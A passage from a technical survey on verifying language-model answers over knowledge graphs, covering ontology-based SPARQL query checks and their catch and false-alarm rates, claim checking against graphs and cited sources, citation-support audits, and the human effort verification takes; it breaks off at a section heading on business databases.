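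On this cleaner test, following paths helped only modestly. GPT-4o answered 54 percent of the questions correctly on its own and 60 percent with Think-on-Graph. Graph-constrained reasoning, with GPT-4o writing the final answers, reached 59 percent. GPT-4.1 reached 57 percent without any graph. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the triples that supported each answer, it reached 85 percent, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right triples. Wang and colleagues' results on questions from the same benchmark support this. Qwen2.5-7B had an F1 score of 85.3 when it read the supporting triples directly, and 79.5 when it explored those same triples through Think-on-Graph.

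## Checking a query against the graph's ontology

When a model answers a question by writing a SPARQL query, software can inspect the query before anyone relies on the result. It can look up the query's names in the graph to see whether they exist. An ontology-based query check also tests whether the query uses those names in ways the ontology allows, and can catch, for example, a query that treats a city as a company. The check needs neither the correct answer nor another call to a language model, so it takes little enough compute to run on every query.

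### How the check works

Suppose a user asks where Cork is, and the model writes a query for the place where Cork "is based". Suppose also that the graph records a type for each thing and that the ontology declares company, city and country disjoint. The check then takes five steps:

1. The software splits the query into triple patterns. This query has only one: Cork, is based in, ?city.
2. It works out from the ontology which type each term must have. "Is based in" has company as its domain and city as its range, so Cork must be a company and ?city must be a city.
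3. It compares these requirements with each other and with the types in the graph. The graph lists Cork as a city, and nothing can be both a city and a company.
4. It flags the query and tells the model that the subject of "is based in" must be a company, but Cork is a city.
5. The model tries again. This time it may use "is in", which leads to Ireland.

The software can also find a clash between two parts of a query without looking at any data. For a term *x*, it collects the types that the query's patterns require:

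*T*(*x*) = {domain(*p*) for each pattern *x p o*} ∪ {range(*p*) for each pattern *s p x*}

If the ontology declares any two types in *T*(*x*) disjoint, the query contains a clash. For example, a model might omit the step through the city and write a query for companies that Acme owns and that are "in" Ireland. The variable ?company must then be both a company, because it is the object of "owns", and a city, because it is the subject of "is in".

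Replacing "owns+" with "owns" in the example query causes no clash. Acme is still a company, ?city is still a city and Ireland is still a country, so the query passes and returns only Birch. A query that starts from Birch instead of Acme passes too.

The two queries that the check flags would also return no rows. If the data obeys the ontology and records the type of every entity, nothing can match a pattern that contains a clash. A system that retries after an empty result would therefore catch both mistakes without an ontology. The check adds an explanation of what went wrong, and it can help when a query returns a value even though nothing matched, such as a count of zero or "false" for a yes-or-no query.

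### The first results

Dean Allemang and Juan Sequeda tested this check in 2024 on business questions about insurance. In Sequeda's earlier work, a model querying a knowledge graph answered 54 percent of those questions correctly. With the check added and a model repairing the flagged queries, the system answered 72 percent correctly, replied "I don't know" to 8 percent and got 20 percent wrong, down from 46 percent. For many users, an "I don't know" is much better than a wrong answer given without warning.

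These figures don't show how often the check flagged a query that was already right, or how much the model would have gained from simply trying again. In *SAGA*, Zhang and Tsuda (2026) ran the method with a different model, gpt-oss-120B, on nine sets of questions about Wikidata and Freebase. Checking and repairing queries raised the F1 score on eight of the nine sets, compared with writing each query in one go. The score doubled on one Wikidata set, from 0.17 to 0.34, but rose only from 0.04 to 0.05 on questions from Wikidata's help forum. A check can report that a relation doesn't suit Cork, but the model still has to find the right relation. The SPINACH agent, which explores the graph before it writes the final query, scored higher on all nine sets.

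### Seven models and three kinds of ontology

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, October 2026) measured separately how many wrong answers such checks catch and how many correct ones they flag. Seven models, consisting of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and five with open weights, answered 210 test questions about Swiss-Prot, the curated part of UniProt. A third of the questions were simple lookups and the rest needed joins, filters or counts. Each model attempted every question three times, which gave 4,410 answers. Of these, 3,383 came with a query that the software could check, and about 15.5 percent of those answers were wrong.

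The checks used ontologies from three sources. UniProt's maintainers wrote the published ontology, which the checks used unchanged. The data-derived ontology summarizes the graph by listing the classes that appear as subjects and objects of each relation, and it allows any combination that occurs at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the third kind from the same summary and some sample entries. It wrote three of these, then three more from a copy in which meaningless codes replaced the names, so that it couldn't just recall UniProt's published ontology.

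Before running any test question, Orzechowski and colleagues registered their main hypotheses, the statistical tests, and the smallest differences they would treat as meaningful. The rates for real answers below are exploratory because they were not part of those registered tests. However, they are closer to what a user would experience than the registered comparisons, which used artificial faults.

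### What a flag is worth

Checking against the published ontology flagged 18.9 percent of wrong answers (the catch rate) and 16.8 percent of correct ones (the false-alarm rate). With the data-derived ontology, the catch rate was 8.2 percent and the false-alarm rate was 3.5 percent.

A user who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that the answer is wrong. That depends on both rates and on how often the system makes mistakes. With *w* for the share of answers that are wrong, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is:

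precision = *wc* / (*wc* + (1 − *w*)*f*)

Suppose 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The published ontology would flag about 47 of the wrong answers and 126 of the correct ones, so about 27 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 25 percent for flagging answers at random. The data-derived ontology would flag about 20 wrong answers and 26 correct ones, so about 44 percent of its flags would be right.

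| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Precision if 25% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 27% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 44% |
| Claude's ontologies, real names | 6.7–43.4% | 3.2–24.3% | 30–41% |
| Claude's ontologies, coded names | 5.0% | 1.8% | 48% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 45% |
| Flag only empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% | 89% |

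In the study itself, fewer answers were wrong, so precision was lower: 17.1 percent for the published ontology and 29.9 percent for the data-derived one. The published ontology did 1.6 points better than random flags, with a margin of error that includes zero. Orzechowski and colleagues point out that Google requires fewer than 10 percent of the warnings from its code-checking tools to be false, whereas most of the warnings from both ontologies were false.

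By the same formula, more than half of the published ontology's flags would be right only if the system got more than 47 percent of its answers wrong. For the data-derived ontology, the threshold is 30 percent.

A pass is even less informative than a flag. In the example with 1,000 answers, 75 percent are correct before any check, compared with 75.5 percent of those that the published ontology passes and 75.9 percent of those that the data-derived one passes. An interface that marked such answers as "verified against the ontology" would mislead its users.

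### Artificial faults and changes of meaning

Orzechowski and colleagues also tested the checks on artificial faults, which they made by altering correct queries. The published ontology caught 60.1 percent of the faults that changed the answer and flagged 15.0 percent of correct queries, while the data-derived one caught 75.6 percent and flagged 9.7 percent. If 25 percent of queries were faulty, precision would be 57 percent for the published ontology and 72 percent for the data-derived one, far above the 27 and 44 percent for real answers.

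The main reason is that most of the artificial faults produce an empty result, while almost all of the models' wrong answers returned plausible rows. Retrying after an empty result would have caught 79.2 percent of the artificial faults with no false alarms, more than any one ontology caught, but it caught only 2.5 percent of the models' wrong answers.

| Artificial fault | Returns no rows | Published ontology catches | Data-derived ontology catches |
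|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| Name of the wrong type | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% |
| Different thing of the same type | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Change of meaning | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |

A change of meaning keeps all the types intact, for example by replacing the smallest value with the largest or by counting distinct items instead of all items. Dropping the plus sign from the Acme query is the same kind of error. Neither ontology caught any of the 245 changes of meaning. A check that randomly flagged the same number of artificial faults as the published ontology did would have caught about 45 percent of these changes.

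Two annotators separately examined 64 wrong answers that the models had produced and no check had flagged. They agreed on the kind of error for 41 of them, and in 34 of those the query took a wrong path through the graph or used a wrong filter or scope. The annotators judged that comparing types could catch almost none of the missed errors, even with a perfect ontology.

The software in this study can check paths of a fixed length, but it returns "unknown" for queries outside the part of SPARQL it supports. For the Acme question, it would therefore pass the wrong query, with "owns", and presumably return "unknown" for the right one, with "owns+". The study does not count "unknown" as flagging a query.

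### Why correct answers get flagged

A check can flag a correct query because the graph uses a relation that its ontology doesn't declare. If the Acme graph's maintainers added "employs" to the data but not to the ontology, a check that requires every name to be declared would flag every query that uses it. In an audit of 32 false alarms from checks against the published ontologies of four graphs, the two annotators agreed on the cause of 28 and attributed 17 of those to an undeclared term.

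The other 11 came from a closed-world reading of the ontology. Suppose a pension fund owns Birch, but nobody has recorded that the fund is a company. An OWL reasoner would infer this from the domain of "owns". The check treats the missing type as a violation and flags a correct query about Birch's owners, although neither the ontology nor the data is wrong.

Switching on the published ontology's rules one group at a time shows which of them do the damage:

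| Rules in use | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Also domain and range | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| Also undeclared terms | 18.9% | 16.8% |

Checks on class membership alone rarely flag correct answers, but they also catch very few wrong ones. Adding domain and range checks catches another 4.9 percent of wrong answers but flags another 8.2 percent of correct ones. In this test, disjointness rules flagged no answer that another rule hadn't already flagged, even though UniProt's ontology declares seven disjoint pairs and Claude added between 73 and 759 to each ontology it wrote from coded names.

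### Ontologies that disagree with their own data

An ontology and its graph sometimes contradict each other. UniProt's ontology declares that the values of a property called "maximum" are floating-point numbers, yet all 139 values in the data are integers. It also declares that five properties can have only one value for each thing, but thousands of entries and citations have two. Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, uses four properties that its ontology doesn't declare, each between about 15,000 and 90,000 times.

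Orzechowski and colleagues found the widest gap between ontology and data in a private graph of nearly a billion triples. In 94.2 percent of the triples, at least one identifier differed from the ontology's, usually because someone had renamed a term. Checks against the published ontology wrongly flagged about 70 percent of the correct answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 of the ontology's terms to the identifiers in the data, the false-alarm rate rose for all six models that gave enough correct answers to measure it. It may have risen because the software could now apply more of the ontology's rules to the data.

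Disagreements can also spread through a hierarchy of classes. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024), in *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, collected 7,027 pairs of classes that Wikidata declares disjoint. Only 51 pairs shared a subclass, but those pairs accounted for almost 10 million cases of a thing belonging to two supposedly disjoint classes. A single declaration can cause many violations because it applies to every subclass. Declaring "abstract entity" and "concrete object" disjoint, for instance, also separates about 1.3 million subclasses of the first from 2.8 million of the second.

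Many of these violations have a common cause. Doğan and Patel-Schneider found 14,480 classes that fell under both sides of a disjoint pair, counting only the most general ones. About three-quarters of them were related to "gene", which Wikidata used both for a sequence of bases, which is information, and for a physical molecule. Removing the link that makes "gene" an abstract entity would resolve most of these. Sometimes the rule itself is wrong. Wikidata declared that no vehicle could be both an aircraft and a watercraft, which rules out seaplanes. A checker that relied on this rule would flag a correct query about seaplanes.

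People who publish a graph can look for such problems before anyone uses the ontology to check queries. They can list the terms and combinations of types that the data uses and compare the list with the ontology. A person can then decide whether each violation is an error in the data or in the rule, whereas a query checker always treats a violation as an error in the query.

### Advantages of the data-derived ontology

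In the registered comparisons, the published ontology did worse than the one derived from the data. The share of correct queries it wrongly flagged was 8.6 percentage points higher, and the share it caught of faults that swapped in a name of the wrong type was 22.3 points lower. It also wrongly flagged a larger share of correct queries than the ontologies Claude wrote from coded names, by 15.7 points. All three differences exceeded the registered margin of 5 points.

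Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their design gave the data-derived ontology two advantages. They built it from the same graph on which they ran the checks, so it can't flag any combination of types that occurs there at least five times. They also used its record of which types occur together to generate the wrong-type faults, so nearly all of these faults were combinations it doesn't allow. The ontology's lead came from faults that swapped in distantly related names. For closely related names, the difference was only 1.3 points and could be due to chance.

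Only the first advantage affects the results on real answers. It is partly a benefit, since a summary of the data will contain every relation in common use, but the summary will also accept common mistakes. If clerks had entered cities as owners five times, the data-derived ontology would allow cities to own companies, while a published ontology could still reject this.

The results also depend on the questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 96 percent of the generated questions right but only 12 percent of 170 questions that people had written about UniProt. On the human-written questions, the published ontology caught 34.3 percent of wrong answers and flagged 11.7 percent of correct ones, and its precision was 8.7 points higher than random flagging. The data-derived ontology caught less than 1 percent of wrong answers. But on 101 human-written questions about Rhea, the published ontology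 flagged wrong and correct answers equally often, at about 42 percent. The rates for correct answers are uncertain because there were so few of them. Even so, the UniProt result shows that a published ontology can give useful warnings when a model gets most answers wrong.

Two earlier query checkers did no better on the generated questions. Orzechowski and colleagues applied Allemang and Sequeda's eight printed rules, which flagged 87.8 percent of wrong answers and 90.2 percent of correct ones. The first six rules alone did better, flagging 34.8 percent of wrong answers and 22.1 percent of correct ones. The validator from SPARQL-LLM, the system that won the 2026 translation contest, flagged 5.5 percent of wrong answers and 6.5 percent of correct ones. Smeros and colleagues found that removing this validator lowered their system's score. Both findings may hold, because the validator in SPARQL-LLM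 also relays syntax and execution errors, which an agent that has already run its query will often have fixed.

### What happens after a flag

Flagging a correct answer does little harm if the model keeps that answer. When a check against the published ontology flagged their answers, models corrected 28 of about 99 wrong answers and changed only 5 of about 480 correct answers to wrong ones. The roughly 580 retries produced a net gain of 23 correct answers, equal to 0.7 percent of all the answers checked. A typical retry took 46 seconds and used about 66,000 tokens.

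It isn't clear whether the warning's content mattered. When the message was only "Please re-check your answer", the models corrected 20 percent of the flagged wrong answers instead of 28 percent, but they also changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones. In the registered comparison of the two messages, accuracy after the retry differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Part of the benefit people attribute to ontology checks may therefore come from letting the model try again.

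Using both ontologies together didn't help either. The combined check flagged 19.5 percent of wrong answers and 17.8 percent of correct ones, almost the same as the published ontology alone.

A language model can act as the judge instead. In this study, each model reviewed its own answers, given the question, the query and the rows. This caught 40.3 percent of the wrong answers, about twice as many as the published ontology did, with a similar false-alarm rate. Because the judge is given the question, it can detect a query that answers a different question. In a test with artificial faults, Claude caught all 41 of the faults it was given that changed the query's meaning.

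But when models retried after the judge's flags, they corrected 40 wrong answers and made 83 correct ones wrong. Models abandoned a correct answer after about 18 percent of the judge's false alarms, compared with 1 percent of those from the published ontology. It may be better to show such a judge's warnings to a person than to let the model revise its answer automatically.

### Using the ontology while the model writes the query

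Giving a model the ontology before it writes a query can be more useful than checking the query afterward. A model that has read that "is based in" connects companies to cities is less likely to query where the city of Cork is based. If the ontology is incomplete, the model can still use a relation it finds by exploring the graph, whereas a strict check would flag that relation as undeclared.

In *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, Fitch and Kurtz (2026) tested which parts of an ontology a model needs. They wrote an ontology for an archive of brain scans, with readable names such as "hasHandedness" and a comment explaining what each property means. They then removed information from the prompt and counted how many of 21 questions the best combination of model and settings answered correctly.

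| Ontology in the prompt | Questions right |
|---|---|
| Full ontology | 21 |
| No comments or labels | 17 |
| Short list of names, with data types | 15 |
| Short list of names | 13 |
| Generic codes in place of names | 1–4 |

Readable names mattered most, and the comments also helped. Data types raised the score by only two questions, which is too few to rule out chance. The perfect score is a poor guide to how the system would do on new questions, because Fitch and Kurtz revised the ontology and the instructions whenever a test question failed. The whole ontology is about 18,000 tokens, so it fits easily in a prompt, but Wikidata's would not fit.

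*Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026) cites an older result in which GPT-4o's F1 score on bioinformatics questions rose from 0.08 to 0.91. The improved version had part of the ontology in its prompt, but also example queries and a validator, so the gain can't be credited to the ontology alone. When Smeros and colleagues removed the components of their own system one at a time, they found that the examples mattered most, followed by class information and then validation. Class information helped on a private company graph but hardly at all on DBpedia, which the model had already partly learned.

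In Orzechowski and colleagues' study, the benefit of putting an ontology in the prompt also depended on the model. Gemma-4-31B answered 15.7 percent of the UniProt questions correctly with no ontology, 44.4 percent with the published one and 52.7 percent with the data-derived one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 95 and 96 percent in all three conditions. Across the seven models, the data-derived ontology beat the published one by 2.1 percentage points, a registered result with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. On Rhea, it had a clear lead only for the two weakest models.

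Zhang and Tsuda's system, SAGA, applies the ontology while an agent explores the graph. When the agent looks up an entity, the software hides any relation whose declared domain doesn't match the entity's types. It keeps relations with no declared domain, so a gap in the ontology never removes an option. When asked whether President Jackson was involved in a war, the agent first found the entry for the United States. The software hid the relation "conflict", which doesn't apply to countries, and the agent searched again and found Andrew Jackson. SPINACH, which lacks the filter, used that relation on the United States.

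SAGA scored higher than SPINACH on all nine of Zhang and Tsuda's test sets, but declared domains explain only a small part of its lead. On four of the sets, F1 scores averaged 0.49 for SAGA and 0.37 for SPINACH. SAGA's average fell to 0.46 without any declared domain rules, and to 0.44 with three-quarters of them in place. SAGA also tracks the types it has already seen, predicts the answer's type, and can sample types from the data when the ontology gives none.

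The filter also hid 37.9 percent of the relations that the correct queries needed, usually because a declared domain was too narrow or used different classes from the data. The agent could sometimes find a hidden relation through another entry. Types also didn't prevent errors in a query's logic. When a user asked whether the writer Frank Herbert was still alive, SAGA found his date of death, but its query counted as a "yes".

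A developer might put the data-derived ontology in the prompt and check queries against the published one, so that the check doesn't repeat what the model has already read. Using the published ontology for both lowered the share of remaining wrong answers that the check caught by about 14 points. With separate ontologies for the prompt and the check, one retry raised accuracy on UniProt by 1.0 point on average, but the same arrangement lowered Qwen3.8's accuracy on a company's graph by 3.8 points.

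## Checking written answers against a graph or against cited text

A system can write the right query, get the right rows and still give the user a wrong answer, because a language model usually turns the rows into prose and may add claims that the rows don't support. Suppose it answers the example question like this: "Acme controls two companies in Ireland, Birch and Cedar, both based in Cork. Birch bought Cedar in 2024 to win customers in Dublin." The first sentence puts Cedar in the wrong city, and the second adds a date and a motive that are not in the graph.

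A checker can compare the sentences in an answer with the graph or with passages of text. Either way, it needs only the answer from the system that wrote it, so it can also check answers from systems that never used a graph.

### Looking up each claim in the graph

To check prose against a graph, software or a model splits the answer into single claims and matches the names in each claim to identifiers in the graph. It then looks for the triples that would make each claim true and labels the claim supported, contradicted or not found.

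*A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) recommends splitting claims into triples rather than into shorter sentences, because a short sentence can still contain several facts. "Birch and Cedar are both based in Cork" is a simple sentence, but half of it is wrong. Splitting it into two triples lets a checker judge each half separately.

| Claim in the answer | Result of the lookup |
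|---|---|
| Acme controls Birch | Supported by one row |
| Acme controls Cedar | Supported by two rows |
| Birch is based in Cork | Supported by one row |
| Cedar is based in Cork | Contradicted, if a company can have only one base |
| Acme controls no other company in Ireland | Supported only under the closed-world reading |
| Birch bought Cedar in 2024 | Ownership supported, date not found |
| Birch wanted customers in Dublin | No relation for motives |

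To mark a claim "contradicted", the checker needs both a row and a rule that makes the claim incompatible with that row. The row that places Cedar in Dublin conflicts with a claim that it is based in Cork only if a company can't have two bases, and the example ontology has no such rule. Without one, the checker would have to return "not found". A claim that Acme owns another company can't conflict with the existing "owns" rows, because Acme can own any number of companies.

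If a graph is incomplete, failing to find a claim in it doesn't show that the claim is false. If the answer had named a fifth company, Echo, the lookup would fail whether the model had invented Echo or the graph's builders had missed it. A checker using the graph extracted from threat reports would miss more than half of the facts that annotators had marked in those reports. A checker can also miss a fact that is in the graph, for instance if it doesn't match "acquired" to "owns". The checker in *ClaimPKG* (2025) labels every claim either supported or refuted, so it has no separate label for a claim that the graph neither supports nor refutes.

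Some checkers build small graphs from the text they are checking, so they don't need an existing graph. *GraphCheck* (2025) describes one that extracts triples from both the claim and a source document, then gives a model the two graphs along with the text. This adds an extraction step, which can fail. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) reports 53 percent balanced accuracy for a triple-based checker of summaries, where guessing would score 50 percent. The score was probably low partly because the checker counted every failed extraction as a hallucination by the model that wrote the summary.

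### Causes, opinions and qualifications

A graph's maintainers could add a relation for motives, but one triple would hardly capture why Birch bought Cedar. Opinions are similarly hard to check against a graph, which can record that an analyst called Cedar a bargain but can't establish whether it was one.

Qualifications are riskier, because a claim can lose them and still seem to match the evidence. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studies a question-answering system built on FoodAtlas, a graph that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. FoodAtlas links foods to the chemicals they contain, and chemicals to the diseases they correlate with. The system might turn a question about whether honey relieves a cough into one about which chemicals in honey correlate negatively with coughing. A correlation doesn't show that the chemical helps, and the triple gives no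 amount, so honey might contain too little to have an effect. Two of the food scientists who used the system noticed that information about dosage, intake and concentration was missing. A checker that ignored these gaps could mark "honey helps with cough" as supported.

### Google's DataGemma experiments

Public statistics fit into a graph more easily, because each figure belongs to a particular measure, place and date. Data Commons, a graph that Google runs, combines figures from the United Nations, census bureaus, health ministries and other public bodies. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing When to Ask*, report that it holds more than 250 billion data points. They tested two ways of connecting it to Google's small Gemma models, and Google released the resulting models as DataGemma.

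In the first design, the model answers from memory but writes a plain-language question beside each statistic. Next to a figure for renewable energy, it might write "What share of the world's energy came from renewables in 2021?" Software matches the question to a variable, a place and one of a fixed set of query templates, and Data Commons returns a figure. The reader sees both figures and the source of the Data Commons figure. To train the model, the researchers took about 400 answers that contained statistics, had a larger model insert the questions, and rewrote the bad questions by hand. They used plain language because Data Commons has millions of variables, and teaching a model all their identifiers would have been impractical.

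The researchers wrote 101 test questions. The table covers the 366 cases for the smaller model and the 114 for the larger one in which Data Commons returned a figure to compare with the model's.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons figure correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's figure correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both correct | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The figures from Data Commons were right far more often than the models' own, but they were less useful for checking a figure that might be right. Data Commons did not return a correct figure for 8 of the 19 that the larger model got right, so a reader who always trusted it would have replaced those 8 with worse figures. Most errors occurred when the interface returned a related statistic, often because it lacked data for the exact one.

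Coverage was also low. Radhakrishnan and colleagues write that only 23 to 24 percent of the models' questions got a response. Their counts imply higher rates. The smaller model got 366 figures from 793 questions (46 percent), and the larger got 114 from 407 (28 percent). Figures were most often missing because Data Commons didn't have the data. It has far more data for the United States than for other countries.

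In the second design, a small model writes the questions first, software fetches whole tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, composes the answer from them. About 99 percent of the figures in these answers matched the tables, but the conclusions the model drew from them were right only 72 to 76 percent of the time. For example, it concluded from a median age of 35 that there was a large population of young professionals and families, which the data didn't establish. Checking each number against its table would not have caught this error. Only 24 to 29 of the 101 answers used any figures from Data Commons.

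Google now offers access to Data Commons through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools and data. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced software that lets any compatible agent query Data Commons, so developers no longer need a specially trained model. Its first user was the ONE Campaign, which built a tool for searching data on health financing. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) reports that Google has hosted the service for free since February 2026. Google's *Announcing the Data Commons Gemini CLI extension* suggests comparing figures from Data Commons with those from a web search, which is close to DataGemma's first design. Current models probably write better questions than Gemma did, but they still can't retrieve data that Data Commons lacks, and neither Shah nor Moscoe reports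 how often the agents get the right figure.

### Testing a claim against a cited passage

To check a claim against text, a person or a model opens the cited source, finds the relevant passage and determines whether it supports the claim. A public notice of the sale could support "Birch bought Cedar in 2024". If Birch's annual report explains the purchase, it could also support a claim about the motive, which the graph could not.

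*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes cited sources that don't exist from real sources that don't support the claim. A source can also support only part of a claim. Even full support doesn't make a claim true, since the source may be wrong or out of date.

A citation doesn't necessarily show where the model got a statement. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that whether the model cited a passage was separable from whether the statement came from that passage.

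### How often citations support the text

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) audits 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows with its search results, all on medical questions. The overviews contained 24,060 statements, about half of which could be scored against a cited page. An automatic judge found that the cited page supported 47 percent of the statements that could be scored. Of all the statements, 21 percent were factual but had no citation. Excluding headings and conversational text, only about 29 percent of statements had a citation that the judge accepted.

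The result of such an audit depends heavily on how it treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open-weight models on unsolved questions in biomedicine. Nearly all the papers they cited existed. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37 percent fully supported the claim, 47 percent supported part of it, and 16 percent pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support as good enough would raise the share of good citations from 37 to 84 percent. The result also depends on the judge. When Claude Opus replaced the first judge, a GLM model, the share of citations judged to point to the wrong paper fell from 16 to 11 percent.

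Results for research agents, which search many sources and write long reports, also vary widely. On *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's agent to 94 percent for Claude with search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* also cites DRACO, a 2026 benchmark built from real requests to Perplexity, on which the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40 to 68 percent for three AI search engines and 79 percent for GPT-5's research mode. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues judged only about 11 percent of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported.

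These studies used different questions, systems and judges, so their figures can't show whether citations improved between 2025 and 2026. But in most of them, the cited sources often didn't fully support the claims. The number of citations is also little help in deciding which answers to trust. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85 percent of its answers, the lowest share among the six models tested, and was right 94 percent of the time. GPT-5 cited sources in 98 percent and was right 85 percent of the time.

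### Models that verify from memory

A language model can also judge a claim from its parametric knowledge, without a graph or passage. This may still be useful when the same model wrote the claim, because models often recognise facts they can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this gap in *The Future of Facts* by training eight small open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They tested whether each model could state the fact, accept a correct version and reject a false one.

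All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to state the original facts declined faster than their ability to verify them.

The researchers then trained the models on changed versions of the facts. The models gave the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked to verify each answer, they accepted both. If Cedar moved from Dublin to Lyon, a model trained on its old and new filings might confirm either city as its address. The new filings need not state that the old address is no longer valid.

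Larger commercial models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song held a particular place in the American charts in a particular week. The models wrongly accepted songs that had held that place the week before or after more often than they accepted other songs from the top ten.

Verification was still useful where recall was poor. Asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80 percent of the correct ones and rejected 88 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it has a 70 percent chance of accepting only Alice's score (0.80 × 0.88) and a 2.4 percent chance of accepting only Bob's (0.20 × 0.12). Otherwise it accepts both or neither,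 so they know to look the score up.

Used as a checker, this model would catch 88 percent of wrong claims and wrongly flag 20 percent of correct ones. If a quarter of the claims were wrong, about 59 percent of its flags would be right, compared with 27 percent for the published ontology in the tests of query checks. However, the wrong scores in this test were made by randomly changing the right ones, and a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to spot. Asking a second model helps only to a limited extent, because both models can fail on the same questions. Even on share-price data, where GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90 percent of the time, they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

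Both models now have successors, which may do better. More reasoning did not close the gap in these tests, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect claims. Davidson and colleagues did not test models that could look up information. A model that reads a passage before judging a claim relies less on memory, though the two judges in *OpenBioRQ* still disagreed about many papers.

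### The work left for a person

For a single claim, the two kinds of evidence leave a reader with different work.

| | Graph | Cited text |
|---|---|---|
| What the reader does | Confirms that the row concerns the right things and that its relation means what the sentence means | Opens the source, finds the passage and decides whether it supports the whole claim |
| Claims it can cover | Those with a suitable relation and a recorded fact | Those that some available text addresses |
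| Errors that can remain | False or outdated rows, wrong matches, lost qualifications | False or outdated sources, misjudged or partial support |

Checking an answer against cited passages takes time. In a user test of *PageGuide* (2026), a browser extension that highlights evidence on a web page, people took about 70 seconds per task when the evidence was text. Highlighting didn't change this time, but it raised accuracy from 67 to 81 percent. In *HoT* (2025), however, 63 students checked answers about 15 seconds faster when the relevant facts were highlighted in the text. *Sources of Truth* (2026) found a median of 10 to 12 citations in English answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google. At the 70 seconds measured for *PageGuide*, checking them all would take 12 to 14 minutes.

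Structured data can also speed up checking, if software has already linked each claim to the right entry. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues had a model write a reference to a data field instead of each value. Software then filled in the value, and readers could hover over it to see which field it came from. In summaries of basketball games, more than 99 percent of the references pointed to the right field. Searching the data for a matching number found the right field less than half the time, because the same number often appears in several places.

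Sixty people then checked such summaries, some of which contained a planted error. With the links, they took 20 percent less time on average and were no more or less likely to spot an error. The method guarantees only that a linked value matches its field, so the words around it can still be wrong, as in "Cedar has just moved to Dublin".

Without such links, the lookup can be too hard. In *Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (2018), eight people checked claims in news articles and similar texts against databases. They scored an F1 of 0.96 when software proposed likely queries for each claim, but only 0.39 when they had to write the queries themselves, even though seven of the eight were computer science majors.

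None of these experiments had people check the same claims once with graph rows and once with cited passages. The closest comparison, *When Text Simplification Is Not Enough* (2020), tested comprehension. People answered questions about dietary supplements correctly 86 percent of the time from a drawn graph and 93 percent of the time from text that experts had simplified by hand, with no significant difference in speed. They did better with the graph than with the original text. These results give little reason to assume that graphs are easier to read than well-written passages.

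People may also trust structured evidence too readily. Lee and colleagues planted errors in their system and asked five students to check its answers against tables of triples. The students usually read the answer first and then looked for rows that matched it. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided the answer looked right. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, saw similar behaviour among 14 practitioners who knew both graphs and language models. The participants used a tool that draws the query as a diagram, and the model was known to get some of the questions wrong. Some participants trusted wrong answers because the diagram looked the way they expected, and others thought up reasons why a wrong result might be right. Both studies were small, and neither included a group that checked cited passages.

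Lee and colleagues then built an interface that shows the evidence before the answer and lets users open the source sentence behind a triple. Six food scientists tried it in a test with no planted errors. One doubted a triple listing curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric, as a component of blueberries, and opened its source. The paper described an experiment in which researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries. A lookup would have marked the claim as supported, so finding the mistake required someone who knew the subject to read the original text.

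## Comparing graphs and plain databases on business questions

Most companies already keep their data in relational databases, as tables that people query in SQL. SQL queries are as exact and repeatable as SPARQL queries, so the usual argument for putting a graph on top of a database is that a language model will then write correct queries more often. The best-known evidence is an insurance benchmark from 2023, which two other companies have since rerun in part. Companies with an interest in the result produced most of the evidence. Four of them, data.world, dbt Labs, Bodo and Cube, sell products related to what they tested, and each one's results favoured its own approach.

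### Forty-three insurance questions

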